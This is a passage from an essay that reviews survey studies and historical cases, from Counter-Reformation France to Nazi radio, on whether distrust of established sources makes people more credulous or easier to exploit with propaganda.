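In both studies, credulity significantly predicted poorer discernment and more belief in fake headlines. The only significant result for mistrust was the 0.12 in the second study, where mistrustful people were slightly more likely to accept fake headlines. All these effects are small. Someone one standard deviation above average on credulity would be at about the 44th percentile for discernment instead of the 50th, and all the measures together explained no more than 9% of the differences between people in any analysis.

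The two studies' results on mistrust differ less than they seem to. The first analysis also controlled for conspiracy mentality and reflective thinking, but the second did not. Since conspiracy mentality correlates with both mistrust and belief in fake headlines, controlling for it weakens the association between the two. The simple correlation between mistrust and accepting fake headlines was 0.06 in the first study and 0.14 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

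Mistrustful people did not rate the real headlines as less accurate either. A stricter threshold for belief would have lowered their ratings of both real and fake headlines, so this kind of mistrust did not make people stricter with news. The questionnaire may be one reason, since most people don't have news in mind when they think about being hurt by someone they believed. The original version, which both studies used, also counted people as more mistrustful if they agreed with a statement that they preferred finding things out on the internet to asking people. But people write what is on the internet, so anyone who agrees is replacing one group of informants with another. Campbell and colleagues later dropped this statement too.

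Mistrust and credulity both correlated with conspiracy beliefs. In the first study, conspiracy mentality correlated at 0.30 with mistrust and 0.23 with credulity. Correlations with specific COVID-19 conspiracy theories were weaker, between 0.09 and 0.19. In the second study, vaccine hesitancy correlated at 0.21 with mistrust and 0.22 with credulity. High trust was not significantly related to any of these outcomes after Tanzer and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so it did not protect people from conspiracy theories.

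These results don't support the idea that mistrust protects people from false claims, and they only weakly support the idea that it makes people believe more false claims. Credulity predicts being fooled better than mistrust does, and mistrust matters mainly because many mistrustful people are also credulous.

### Powerful and powerless sources

The narrow version of the claim is that people who reject established sources become less critical of outside ones. Testing this requires varying the source of a statement, as Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein did in *Using Power as a Negative Cue* (2018). The paper reports one correlational study of 275 people and three experiments with 195, 464 and 225 people. The researchers asked participants how credible they found different sources of historical knowledge. The higher a person's conspiracy mentality, the less credible they found powerful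 sources and the more credible they found powerless ones.

This result is closer to the uneven pattern than anything in the headline studies, but it does not show that conspiracy-minded people prefer outsiders. Suppose an average reader gives a university historian 7 out of 10 for credibility and an unknown amateur 3, while a conspiracy-minded reader gives each of them 5. The conspiracy-minded reader finds the historian less credible and the amateur more credible than the average reader does, but prefers neither. The headline of PsyPost's *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias* (2018) likewise describes the result as a weaker bias in favour of historical experts.

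If historians are right more often than amateurs, a reader who treats them alike is ignoring useful information and can still be easier to mislead. In the PsyPost interview, Imhoff similarly argues that nobody can experience everything personally or follow every scientific discovery. He thinks a university affiliation or a good newspaper's name can be a valid reason to believe something, provided people still examine the argument. But the experiments measured whom people found credible, so they don't show whether conspiracy-minded participants ended up with more false beliefs.

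A survey found a weaker version of the same pattern. Martinez, Shevlin and colleagues (2022), in *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, used answers from 2,025 people in the United Kingdom, 1,951 in Spain and 1,041 in Ireland, collected at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. People high in conspiracy mentality trusted parliament, government and political parties less, but trusted informal sources more. The survey defined informal sources as websites, social media, and family or friends.

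After allowing for the other kinds of trust, conspiracy mentality correlated at −0.19 with political trust and at 0.11 with trust in informal sources. Political trust on its own therefore accounts for about 3.6% of the differences in conspiracy mentality, and informal trust for about 1.2%. The survey put a sister's advice in the same category as an anonymous website, so it can't show whether conspiracy-minded people trusted one more than the other.

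These respondents mostly distrusted politicians, so their distrust was not blanket. They trusted newspapers and broadcasters only very slightly less than other people did, and they trusted scientists and doctors very slightly more once Martinez and colleagues had allowed for the other kinds of trust. The researchers also separated conspiracy mentality from paranoia, the belief that other people mean to harm you personally. Paranoid people tended to distrust strangers' faces, whereas conspiracy-minded people did not. Surprisingly, paranoid people also trusted informal sources more (0.16), perhaps because frightened people rely on a small circle they know. If so, anxiety about other people may be part of why people turn to informal sources, even when they don't distrust official ones.

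### Populist attitudes and gullibility

Researchers define populist attitudes as the view that society is a struggle between a corrupt elite and a good people. These attitudes include distrust of one kind of established authority, so they can help test whether such distrust goes with credulity. *Populist Gullibility* (van Prooijen, Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) begins with an analysis of 70,882 survey responses from 13 European Union countries. In every country, people with stronger populist attitudes tended to have a stronger conspiracy mentality, but the correlation ranged from 0.07 in Romania to 0.66 in Sweden. This is only modest evidence of credulity, because both scales measure suspicion of the powerful.

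Van Prooijen and colleagues then ran two studies, of 305 and 350 Americans, using five non-political news items, such as one about a puppy that suffocated in an aircraft's overhead locker. Some participants saw the items under the banners of mainstream channels such as CNN, and others under invented names such as "US.net". More populist participants found the items more credible whichever banner appeared, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.17. An earlier study had given the same result, although the researchers had expected populists to doubt the mainstream channels and believe the unknown ones.

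This counts against the narrow version, which predicts that people who distrust elites will be strict with CNN and lax with an unknown site. It may be only weak evidence, because people have little reason to suspect CNN of lying about a puppy. They might have judged the two kinds of source differently if the story had been political.

The news items are not a very good measure of gullibility either, because they were obscure but true, so the participants who believed them were right. In the first American study, people who found the items more credible also did better on a test of reflective thinking (a correlation of 0.19) and believed conspiracy theories less (−0.14). Gullible people would probably have shown the opposite pattern. It is fairer to say that populists had a lower threshold for believing surprising news. Because none of the items were false, the results can't show whether populists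 were worse at telling true news from false.

Other measures in the same studies are better evidence. Participants rated the profundity of sentences made of randomly chosen buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". People with stronger populist attitudes tended to rate them as more profound, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.14. They also tended to believe more strongly in specific conspiracy theories, including that the Moon landings were a hoax (0.32 and 0.27), and in supernatural phenomena such as astrology (0.24 and 0.10, the second not quite significant).

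The populists did not seem to be worse at reasoning. In the first American study, they did slightly better than others on the reflection test. In the second, they reported more faith in their own hunches, which statistically accounted for much of their belief in conspiracy theories and the supernatural. This is consistent with people rejecting experts and relying on intuition instead, but the same results could appear if some people agree with whatever statements a questionnaire contains. Van Prooijen and colleagues tested for this in the European survey by using only the populism statements with reversed wording, and the link with conspiracy mentality remained. They accept that they cannot rule out this agreement bias entirely, and it is more likely to have affected the American results.

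### The choice of test items

Many surveys measure conspiracy belief with theories that are almost certainly false. Someone who believes that aliens run the government may be suspicious of governments or may believe all sorts of strange things, and these surveys can't distinguish the two. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, argue that this could explain why conspiracy believers so often do badly on reasoning tests. If every theory in a survey is implausible, poor reasoners will score high whether or not they are suspicious of anyone.

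Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024), in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory*, tested the idea in two studies with 563 people in total. In the first, they invented conspiracy theories, and a separate group rated how plausible each one was. One plausible theory involved a shadowy organisation using artificial intelligence to sway elections, and one implausible theory involved an unpopular government faking a terrorist attack at a railway station. People who did worse on the reflection test and were more impressed by meaningless sentences believed the implausible theories more. Neither measure was linked to belief in the plausible ones.

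Some people would classify those two theories differently, so the second study used evidence to vary how plausible a conspiracy was. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, including a conspiracy. Over three rounds, they received more evidence supporting either the conspiracy or another explanation. Again, weaker reasoning was associated only with belief in conspiracies that the evidence did not support. The title of an earlier paper by Hattersley, Brown and colleagues (2022), *Of tinfoil hats and thinking caps*, states similarly that reasoning is more strongly related to implausible conspiracy beliefs than to plausible ones.

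This weakens the claim that suspicious people reason badly but doesn't refute it. Frenken and colleagues also measured conspiracy mentality with vaguer statements that are harder to call true or false. People who scored high on it believed both plausible and implausible theories more, but the link was markedly stronger for the implausible ones. High scorers seem to have given too little weight to evidence against a conspiracy. Hubeny and colleagues likewise found poorer discernment among conspiracy-minded readers of political headlines.

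Laziness may not be the cause, though. In *Thinking false and slow* (2023), an analysis of 664 people, those who endorsed implausible claims did worse on the reflection test but spent significantly longer on it. Advice to slow down and think would probably not help them much.

Some suspicions are correct, and a good scale should not count them as a symptom. In the 1960s, American activists suspected that their government was infiltrating their movements. Burglars later took files from an FBI office and gave them to the press, which exposed the programme, known as COINTELPRO. Martinez and colleagues' scale includes the statement that many important things happen in the world about which the public never hears, and anyone who remembers COINTELPRO has good reason to agree with it.

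Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt tried to separate irrational suspicion from rational scepticism in their *Conspiracy Mentality Scale* (2019), which has a set of statements for each. A person can score high on scepticism by accepting that governments keep secrets and officials sometimes lie, without believing that hidden groups control everything. This is roughly the difference between doubting particular institutions and blanket distrust. Still, no list of statements can fully separate the two, because the same answer may be sensible in one country and foolish in another. Imhoff and Bertlich note that conspiracy mentality is usually higher in more corrupt countries, where more of the statements may be true. They predict that the link between conspiracy mentality and poor reasoning would weaken or even reverse there.

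The choice of survey items can also create correlations with attitudes that have nothing to do with reasoning. Imhoff and Bertlich found that people who believed implausible conspiracy theories were less supportive of democratic principles, but the link disappeared when they adjusted for belief in implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies. Tanzer and colleagues made no such adjustment, so some of their correlations between conspiracy beliefs and credulity may also come from the choice of items.

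### Believing two theories that cannot both be true

In 2012 Michael Wood and colleagues reported that people who thought Princess Diana had been murdered were also more likely to think she had faked her own death. Many writers took this as proof that conspiracy believers accept anything that contradicts the official story. If that were right, a propagandist could get them to believe any story the authorities denied.

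Belief that Diana was murdered can correlate positively with belief that she faked her death, even if no one in the survey believes both. Suppose most respondents think she died in an ordinary car accident. They will strongly disagree with both theories, and their pairs of low scores can be enough to produce a positive correlation across the whole sample.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this in four studies with 7,641 people and 28 pairs of contradictory theories. They asked participants whether they believed the official account of each event, then analysed believers and disbelievers separately.

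| Group | Average correlation between the two contradictory theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| People who rejected the official account | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, where the theories had a person both dead and alive | −0.25 |

People who rejected an official account mostly favoured one alternative over the other. Among British participants who rejected the official account of Diana's death, average agreement was 3.68 out of 5 that the government murdered her and 1.31 that she faked her death. The results were less clear for some other topics. In a Dutch sample, people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to believe that it is not happening if they also believed that it is happening naturally (0.33). Those theories contradict each other, but someone who only wants to deny human responsibility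 could be drawn to both.

Some people do hold contradictory beliefs, and van Prooijen and colleagues accept that. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* reports that 15% of respondents thought it probably or definitely true both that China had released the virus as a weapon and that the United States had released it by accident, and 34% thought the same of deliberate and accidental release by China. These are shares of people, so the objection about correlations doesn't apply to them. However, *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* suggests that respondents may interpret the questions in ways that avoid the contradiction. Someone who ticks "probably true" twice may only mean that both theories deserve to be taken seriously. Levy's raccoon survey also showed that some people who endorse contradictory theories are probably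 not answering sincerely.

The dispute continues in *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, which objects to how earlier studies assessed incoherence and reanalyses eight studies with 8,590 participants, using a stricter definition of contradiction and a Bayesian measure. Such a measure can detect contradictions that agreement scales miss. Someone who gives a 70% chance that Diana was murdered and a 40% chance that she faked her death has made a mistake, because the probabilities add up to 110%, even though that person considers only one theory more likely than not.

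The safest reading of these studies is that people who reject an official account do not usually accept every alternative to it, so a propagandist would have to offer them a story they found believable. They may still accept that story without good evidence, but the studies did not measure what evidence people had.

### What causes what

Nearly all of these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether mistrust makes people credulous. Credulity could instead lead to mistrust, because someone who is easily taken in gets cheated more often and becomes mistrustful as a result, without getting better at judging whom to believe. That would produce the correlation of 0.59 even if mistrust had no effect on credulity.

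Childhood experience could also cause both mistrust and credulity. In Campbell and colleagues' survey, people who reported more childhood maltreatment scored higher on mistrust (0.29) and credulity (about 0.19). The questionnaire's designers suggest that children with unreliable adults around them learn to expect bad information, and that this damages their ability to judge sources. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Tanzer and colleagues found no direct link between childhood trauma and discernment in either study, only a very small indirect one through mistrust and credulity. Participants also reported their childhoods from memory, and mistrustful adults may remember more mistreatment.

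Following the same people over time helps, but researchers can draw different conclusions from the same data. A 2025 study led by Williams concluded that believing one conspiracy theory makes people more likely to believe others later. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* analysed the same data with two other kinds of statistical model and found contradictory patterns. While the models give conflicting results, the data can't show that one such belief leads to another.

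### Do distrustful people judge others better?

When Nancy Carter and Mark Weber asked who would be better at catching liars, people tended to pick a distrustful person. But the trusting participants were better at it in the job interview study.

Toshio Yamagishi had reached a similar conclusion in Japan in the 1990s. He distinguished general trust, the belief that most people are decent, from gullibility, which is trusting someone despite signs that they are untrustworthy. With Kosugi, he gave students information about an imaginary person and asked how likely that person was to behave honestly. High trusters started with higher expectations, but they reacted more strongly than low trusters to information that cast doubt on the person.

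In another experiment, Yamagishi and colleagues had students who did not know one another talk for half an hour about rubbish collection. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with a partner or gain by exploiting them, and guessed what the others had chosen. The more trusting students guessed more accurately. The psychologist Julian Rotter had already argued in 1980, after reviewing research on his own trust scale, that trusting people are no more gullible than others.

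Yamagishi called trust a form of social intelligence, which he thought people develop by taking the risk of dealing with strangers. The experiments were small, and most participants were students. They tested judgements of people the participants had read about or met, and that skill may not help anyone judge a ministry or a website. However, Stel and colleagues' squinting experiments support the same conclusion, since induced distrust made people worse at telling liars from truth-tellers.

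Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht (2019) studied the same expectation about intelligence in *The Cynical Genius Illusion*. In four studies, people tended to believe that cynics, who think that others act mainly out of selfishness, were cleverer than non-cynics. In three more studies, which used data from about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynical people did worse on average on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. Blanket distrusters may therefore overestimate how well protected they are, since they and the people around them may mistake cynicism for cleverness. These studies do not show that cynics are easier to manipulate, because the tests did not involve lies or propaganda.

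The relationship also depended on the country. More able people tended to be cynical only where cynicism was justified, for example where corruption was common, while less able people were cynical whether or not it was justified. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynicism may be a sensible default for someone who finds it hard to tell honest people from cheats, because trusting nobody at least protects them from being cheated. If so, poor judgement leads to distrust, and a person who gave up the distrust without improving their judgement could end up worse off.

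## Historical cases of propaganda aimed at people who had lost trust

Surveys can show which beliefs mistrustful people tend to hold, but not what happens when somebody sets out to exploit their mistrust. Historians have described several such attempts, and their accounts can show that people who stopped believing one authority sometimes went on to serve another. The accounts can't show how often this happens, because historians write about the distrustful people who were fooled and hardly ever about those who believed nobody and left no trace. The order of events is also weak evidence that distrust made people easier to fool, since a soldier who stops believing his newspaper and then believes a rumour may do so because he is short of sleep.

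### Sceptical arguments against the Calvinists

Calvinism spread so quickly in France in the mid-sixteenth century that the country was soon fighting a civil war. The Calvinists held that the Catholic Church had made mistakes, and they trusted the Bible instead of the Church to decide what Christians should believe. In *Skepticism and the Counter-Reformation in France*, the historian of philosophy Richard Popkin describes how some leading Catholics tried to extend this distrust to everything the Calvinists still relied on, leaving only the Church to trust.

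Gentian Hervet, a Catholic pamphleteer, found a manuscript of Sextus Empiricus in the library of his employer, the Cardinal of Lorraine, and published Sextus in Latin in 1569. He wrote in the preface that sceptical arguments could defeat any human theory, including Calvinism, and hoped that Calvinism's defeat would leave people humble enough to accept the teaching of Christ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism*, the Italian Gianfrancesco Pico della Mirandola had already drawn on Pyrrhonism before Sextus's works were in print.

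In 1595 the future Catholic saint François de Sales argued to the Calvinists that if the whole Church could misunderstand the Bible for a thousand years, then Luther, Calvin and their local minister could misunderstand it too. He told them he marvelled "that you are not always trembling and shaking".

The Jesuit François Veron developed this into a method of debate. The king of France gave him permission to attend Calvinist services and argue with the ministers, and he took them through a series of questions:

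1. How do you know which books belong in the Bible?
2. If the Holy Spirit assures you inwardly, as Calvin said, how do you know that the feeling isn't madness?
3. If you have the right books, how do you know what they mean, when Luther, Zwingli and Calvin disagreed?
4. If you work out the meaning by reasoning, how do you know that you haven't made a mistake this time?

The minister Pierre du Moulin answered the last question by saying that logic comes naturally to people, and that even peasants make syllogisms without thinking about it. Veron mocked a faith that rested on a peasant's reason and asked why one should not accept the decision of a Church council instead.

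But Veron didn't put his four questions to the council. Jean Daillé, another minister, pointed out that the questions would make every text uncertain, including the writings of the Church fathers and the decrees of the councils. Other critics asked how a Catholic could be sure who the pope was, or what he had said. Veron in effect set an impossibly strict standard for Protestant claims and none for Catholic ones.

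Popkin thinks many of the Catholic controversialists felt safe from their own skeptical arguments because they offered no reasons for their faith. Like Montaigne, they accepted it because it was the tradition. Montaigne argued that since people have no good grounds for choosing between religions, they should stay in the one where God has put them. But a woman raised in a Calvinist family in 1620 could have followed the same advice and remained a Calvinist.

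The method evidently won arguments, because a consistory of the French Reformed Churches forbade its ministers to debate with Veron. The ban doesn't show that the method won converts, and French Calvinists could also gain royal favour by converting. They still trusted the Bible and their ministers when Veron met them, so they weren't blanket distrusters. He was trying to make them so, much as the leader of an echo chamber teaches followers to reject outsiders. The word "propaganda" dates from the same period and comes from the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, which Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622.

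### Soldiers who disbelieved the newspapers

In the First World War, French soldiers lost trust in newspapers because of their government's censorship. Marc Bloch, who served in the infantry, wrote in an essay on wartime rumours (Revue de Synthèse historique, 1921) that people suspected the censors of interfering even when they had not, and so disbelieved accurate reports. He quoted a humorist's remark that in the trenches people thought anything could be true except what the censors let the papers print.

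News therefore travelled by word of mouth, as it had before printing. Men at the front lived in small groups and could hardly move without risking death, but once or twice a day some of them went back to the field kitchens to fetch food. There they met men from other parts of the line, and cooks who had talked to the supply drivers, and they took the stories back to their groups. Bloch thought that legends formed in a continuous strip just behind the front lines.

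Marc Bloch watched a false rumour form in September 1917, after his regiment captured a German sentry on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. Bloch questioned the man, a respectable citizen of Bremen. Soon afterwards gunners and drivers were saying that the prisoner had kept a shop before the war in Braisne, a small town a few kilometres away, and must have been a spy. Bremen is *Brême* in French, which sounds much like Braisne. The men knew little geography and were already sure that Germany had filled France with spies. Bloch concluded that a false story spreads widely only when it suits what people already think.

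In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien* (*The Historian's Craft*), Marc Bloch recalled a veterinarian he had met during the First World War. The man refused on principle, and with some reason, to believe anything in the newspapers, but he believed the wildest stories from any chance companion. Bloch commented that scepticism on principle is no more admirable or fruitful than credulity, and that the two easily combine in simple minds.

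The vet closely matches the uneven reader in the first section, who is strict with established sources and lax with everyone else. In a footnote to the 1921 essay, Bloch reports seeing a slightly different pattern, in which the same man swallowed the most fantastic tales and at other times scornfully rejected well-established facts. That man was bad at telling true from false, rather than inclined to trust one kind of source over another. Bloch called the scepticism of the front hardly more than a form of credulity.

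Bloch didn't count such men, and he had other explanations for what they believed, including exhaustion. During the retreat of 1914, one of his superiors told him that the Russians were bombarding Berlin. Bloch vaguely felt that this was absurd, but he was too tired and dejected to reject such a pleasant idea. He was a trained historian and the false report came from an officer, so neither ignorance nor distrust of authority can explain why he accepted it.

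Trust in official sources could do far more harm than this. Bloch draws on the Belgian sociologist Fernand van Langenhove's study of the German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914. They had grown up on stories of French civilians who shot at German troops in 1870, and their sergeants carried a manual on how to deal with rebellious civilians. Many Belgian houses had small holes in the front wall for attaching scaffolding, covered with metal plates. The soldiers thought the holes were for shooting through. When stray bullets hit a village, Bloch thought, troops often blamed the people behind those walls, burned their houses and shot them. After that the soldiers needed to believe in the snipers, since otherwise they had murdered innocent people.

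Bloch's remedy for forged evidence was a better method of examining it. In the seventeenth century the Jesuit Papebroeck became so suspicious of early medieval documents that he judged all the Merovingian charters in the monasteries to be false. His suspicion led him to reject genuine charters along with forged ones. The monk Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 that some were forged and some genuine, and explained how to tell them apart, which helped others judge such documents more accurately.

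Most of this involves no propagandist. Bloch was interested in sincere mistakes and found deliberate lies much less interesting. His evidence supports the claim that the same person can be both distrustful and credulous, but it doesn't show anybody exploiting the combination. Soldiers also kept part of the newspapers' view of the war, including the belief in German spies. Badsey (2014) writes in *Propaganda* that each country's most effective propaganda in that war was aimed at its own people and relied on consensus.

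### Atrocity stories and the reports of genocide

Bloch warned in the Revue de Synthèse historique that legends had become mixed with the real crimes of the German army. He suspected that the story of Germans cutting off children's hands was one of these legends. He wanted somebody to draw up an exact list of the real crimes, because the truth loses force when people mix it with errors.

Arthur Ponsonby, a British Labour politician who had opposed the First World War, collected wartime legends in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1929). The book has chapters on the Belgian baby without hands, the crucified Canadian and the "corpse factory", where the Germans were supposed to have boiled down dead soldiers for fat. By the time he wrote it, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had told Parliament that he accepted Germany's denial of the corpse factory.

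But German troops did kill about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, as the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later established. A reader who dismissed all the atrocity stories as propaganda was therefore wrong about something important. The debunkers could be credulous too. Ponsonby reprinted a series of increasingly lurid newspaper reports, which ended with the claim that priests in Antwerp had been hung as live clappers in their church bells. According to the historian Adrian Gregory, the German press had invented the series during the war.

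The Nazis exploited this disbelief as soon as they were in power. When foreign newspapers reported attacks on German Jews in March 1933, the regime called the reports *Greuelpropaganda* (atrocity propaganda) and presented its boycott of Jewish shops on 1 April as a response to them.

In September 1942 the "Sternbuch cable" reported that the Nazis were murdering the Jews of Poland and making soap and fertiliser from their bodies. According to War History Online, the American magazine *The Christian Century* thought the parallel with the corpse factory story was "too striking to be overlooked". The magazine had some reason to doubt the claim about soap, and historians have found no evidence that the Germans made it from their victims on an industrial scale. But the murders were real, and the resemblance between the two stories was no reason to doubt them.

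Some British officials with much better information made a similar mistake. In November 1942 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, came to London. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he told Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, a senior British intelligence official, about the murder of Jews in the Warsaw ghetto and at the Belzec camp. In August 1943 Cavendish-Bentinck wrote that the reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called a grotesque lie that had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. Although he understood this, he disbelieved the new reports, which were true. Roger Allen, a close colleague, was also doubtful.

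Disbelief was only one reason the news had so little effect. The Jewish Chronicle describes a planning document from July 1941 in which Britain's Ministry of Information advised using atrocity news very sparingly, and only about "indisputably innocent people", which in its view did not include Jews. Officials feared that stories about Jews would stir up antisemitism at home, and later that they would lead the public to demand rescue and refuge. Much of the public may also not have paid attention. MOI Digital's *Atrocity Photographs in the Press* reproduces a secret wartime report on newspaper photographs of Germans hanging Russians. Eleven regional officers replied, and outside Wales most found the public indifferent. Only three mentioned a minority who objected to such propaganda on principle.

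Nor did distrust keep the news from the public altogether. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews.

Distrust after the First World War made people reject true reports of atrocities in the Second, but there is little sign that it made them accept false ones. Henry J. Taylor, an American journalist quoted by War History Online, suggested in 1945 that few of the atrocity stories in the first war were true but most people believed them. Requiring stronger evidence would have helped readers in 1917, but in 1942 it misled them and benefited the murderers.

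### Admirers of the Soviet Union

Many Western intellectuals lost faith in their governments when the Depression put millions out of work after 1929. Some came to admire the Soviet Union, and the German Communist Willi Münzenberg was skilled at organising them. He founded Workers' International Relief in 1921 to help victims of the Russian famine, and later ran newspapers, film companies and committees against imperialism, war and fascism. Communists controlled these "front organisations", but well-known people who were not Communists, including Albert Einstein, let them use their names.

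Münzenberg's causes were often good. In 1933 his circle published the *Brown Book of the Reichstag Fire and Hitler Terror*, which contained much accurate information about Nazi violence along with invented evidence about the fire. A reader who trusted it over more cautious newspapers would have been right about Hitler but wrong about some details. Münzenberg's supporters could thus oppose fascism, as they wanted to, and still be useful to Stalin. Münzenberg broke with Stalin in the late 1930s and died in France in 1940.

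The sociologist Paul Hollander, who had left Hungary after the 1956 uprising, wrote the best-known study of these admirers, *Political Pilgrims* (1981). It covers Western intellectuals who visited the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, and attributes their enthusiasm partly to estrangement, since they were so disappointed with their own societies that they wanted to find a better one. It also points to what Hollander called the techniques of hospitality. Their hosts chose what they saw, put them up in comfort and treated them as important people, which few of their own governments did. Visitors who would have picked apart an official statement in London accepted one in Moscow. George Bernard Shaw came back from his 1931 visit denying that Russians were short of food.

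Soviet propaganda also fooled some people who were comfortable in their own societies, which is evidence against estrangement as the main cause. Édouard Herriot, a former French prime minister, toured Ukraine in 1933, after a famine had begun to kill millions, and declared that he had seen no sign of it. Sidney Webb, a former British cabinet minister, and his wife Beatrice relied heavily on official Soviet documents for *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* (1935), and they dropped the question mark from the second edition. The Webbs' mistake seems to have come less from distrust of authority than from a lifelong respect for official documents, which they extended to a state that did not deserve it.

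Some estranged visitors saw through the Soviet Union's official tours. Malcolm Muggeridge moved to Moscow in 1932, disillusioned with Britain and expecting to admire what he found. He then travelled to the countryside without a guide and sent reports of the famine to the *Manchester Guardian*. André Gide visited as an honoured guest in 1936 and published his criticisms that year.

Hollander's critics object that he treats admiration for the Soviet Union as a psychological problem and says too little about the Depression and the rise of Hitler, which gave people reasons to look for an alternative. He also chose his subjects for their enthusiasm, so his sample includes few estranged people who disliked Moscow or never went, and it can't show whether estrangement made people easier to fool. The historian Michael David-Fox later worked in the archives of the Soviet agencies that looked after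 foreign guests. In *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (2012), he found that relations between visitors and hosts varied much more than the word "pilgrim" suggests.

Some visitors knew more than they admitted. The French novelist Romain Rolland recorded his doubts in a diary during his 1935 visit, but he kept it from publication for fifty years and went on defending the Soviet Union in public because he thought the fight against fascism mattered more. He was useful to Stalin, but "useful idiot" is the wrong name for him because he had a fair idea of what he was doing.

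### Arendt's cynical and gullible followers

Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, tried to explain in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) how movements like the Nazis and the Bolsheviks kept followers whom they had openly lied to. *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations* (Berkowitz, 2024) reproduces a passage in which she describes an audience that was always ready to believe the worst, however absurd, and didn't much mind being deceived because it thought every statement was a lie anyway. A leader could tell such people a fantastic story one day, and if they saw proof the next day that it was false, they would say they had known all along and admire the leader's cleverness.

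Hannah Arendt thought that gullibility and cynicism were present at every level of totalitarian movements, but that "the higher the rank the more cynicism weighs down gullibility" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2022, *Gullibility and Cynicism*, from an essay by Rebecca Solnit). Ordinary members believed more of the propaganda, while the leaders saw it mainly as a tool.

Bloch's vet really believed the rumours, but the followers Arendt describes say afterwards that they never believed the lie. They may be telling the truth, in which case they weren't credulous, or they may have believed it and be saving face. Either way the lie worked, since they stayed with the leader and correcting it had no effect on them.

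In her last public interview, in 1973, Arendt made a different claim. She said that if everybody always lies to you, you end up believing nothing, rather than believing the lies. A government that lies has to keep changing its lies, and people who can no longer believe anything lose their ability to think, judge and act. The danger here is that people stop resisting, even if they don't believe any of the lies. A viral quotation under her name also describes people who no longer believe anything, but Berkowitz shows that somebody rewrote her words, and many people who shared it as a warning about lies evidently didn't check it.

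Arendt read widely in Nazi and Soviet documents, but she didn't measure what followers believed. She also thought that totalitarian movements recruited isolated people who had lost their ties to others. *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), a study of more than two hundred German towns by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, found that people joined the Nazi party faster in towns with more clubs and associations, such as choirs and bowling clubs. This casts doubt on her view that the cynics were isolated people, but it doesn't refute her account of their cynicism, because club members can be cynical too.

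### Nazi radio and what listeners already believed

Economists have measured some of the effects of Nazi propaganda by comparing places in Germany with good and bad radio reception. Reception varied for reasons that had little to do with politics, so the comparison works almost as if radios had been assigned at random. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that radio significantly reduced the Nazi share of the vote between 1930 and 1933, when its political news had an anti-Nazi slant. After the Nazis took over the radio in early 1933, they cancelled out this whole effect within a month.

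These results would be surprising if Germans had taken every statement for a lie, because neither the anti-Nazi news nor the Nazi broadcasts should then have changed many votes. Enough listeners apparently still believed the radio for its political slant to affect votes, and the Nazis gained by taking over a source that people already trusted. Distrust of the broadcasts would have protected a listener in March 1933, but two years earlier it would have shut out news that turned voters against the Nazis.

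*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) also reports that, once the dictatorship was in place, radio helped the party enrol new members and incited ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong, which the researchers judged partly by medieval pogroms. Where it had been weak, the broadcasts reduced support for antisemitic policies, according to an earlier version of the paper (2013).

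Arendt described an audience that would believe any statement, however fantastic. The radio study suggests instead that people judged propaganda by what they already thought, much as they should under Bayes's rule. It measured places rather than individuals, so it can't show how a cynical listener in a particular town reacted. It also covers voters and neighbours, a much wider group than the party members Arendt mainly had in mind.

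The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are generally not gullible. He says they check what others tell them against their existing beliefs and against signs of the speaker's competence and goodwill, and that when they make mistakes, they usually reject too much. In his view, mass persuasion therefore works mainly on people who already agree, or who have no strong opinion and no reason to resist. He draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that Nazi propaganda succeeded where it built on existing prejudices and values. It did much worse when it attacked the churches or defended the killing of disabled people, and many Germans stopped believing its promises of victory once the war was going badly.

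Mercier also thinks that people often accept a rumour because it justifies something they already want to do, and that many who repeat an extraordinary accusation never act as though it were true. Bloch came close to this view when he described the soldiers in Belgium who needed to believe in snipers. The followers Arendt described, who claimed to have known all along, also fit Mercier's account rather well. They may have stayed loyal for reasons that had little to do with whether the story was true.

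A campaign that changes nobody's mind can still get people who are already hostile to act. The neighbours who denounced Jews after hearing Nazi broadcasts did great harm, whether or not the radio had taught them anything new. Mercier's view does not explain where the existing beliefs come from. The German soldiers of 1914, for example, were inclined to see snipers because they had come across them in novels, pictures and army publications since childhood.

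If Mercier is right, blanket distrust can't make people believe just anything, and propagandists still have to offer a story that suits their audience. Distrust could still matter by leading people to dismiss those who argue against that story. The German results from before 1933 are the best evidence here that hearing opposing views can make a difference. But those results are based on reception and votes, and nobody recorded how many Germans could have heard the anti-Nazi news but had stopped believing it.

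## Recent cases: foreign influence operations and high-control groups

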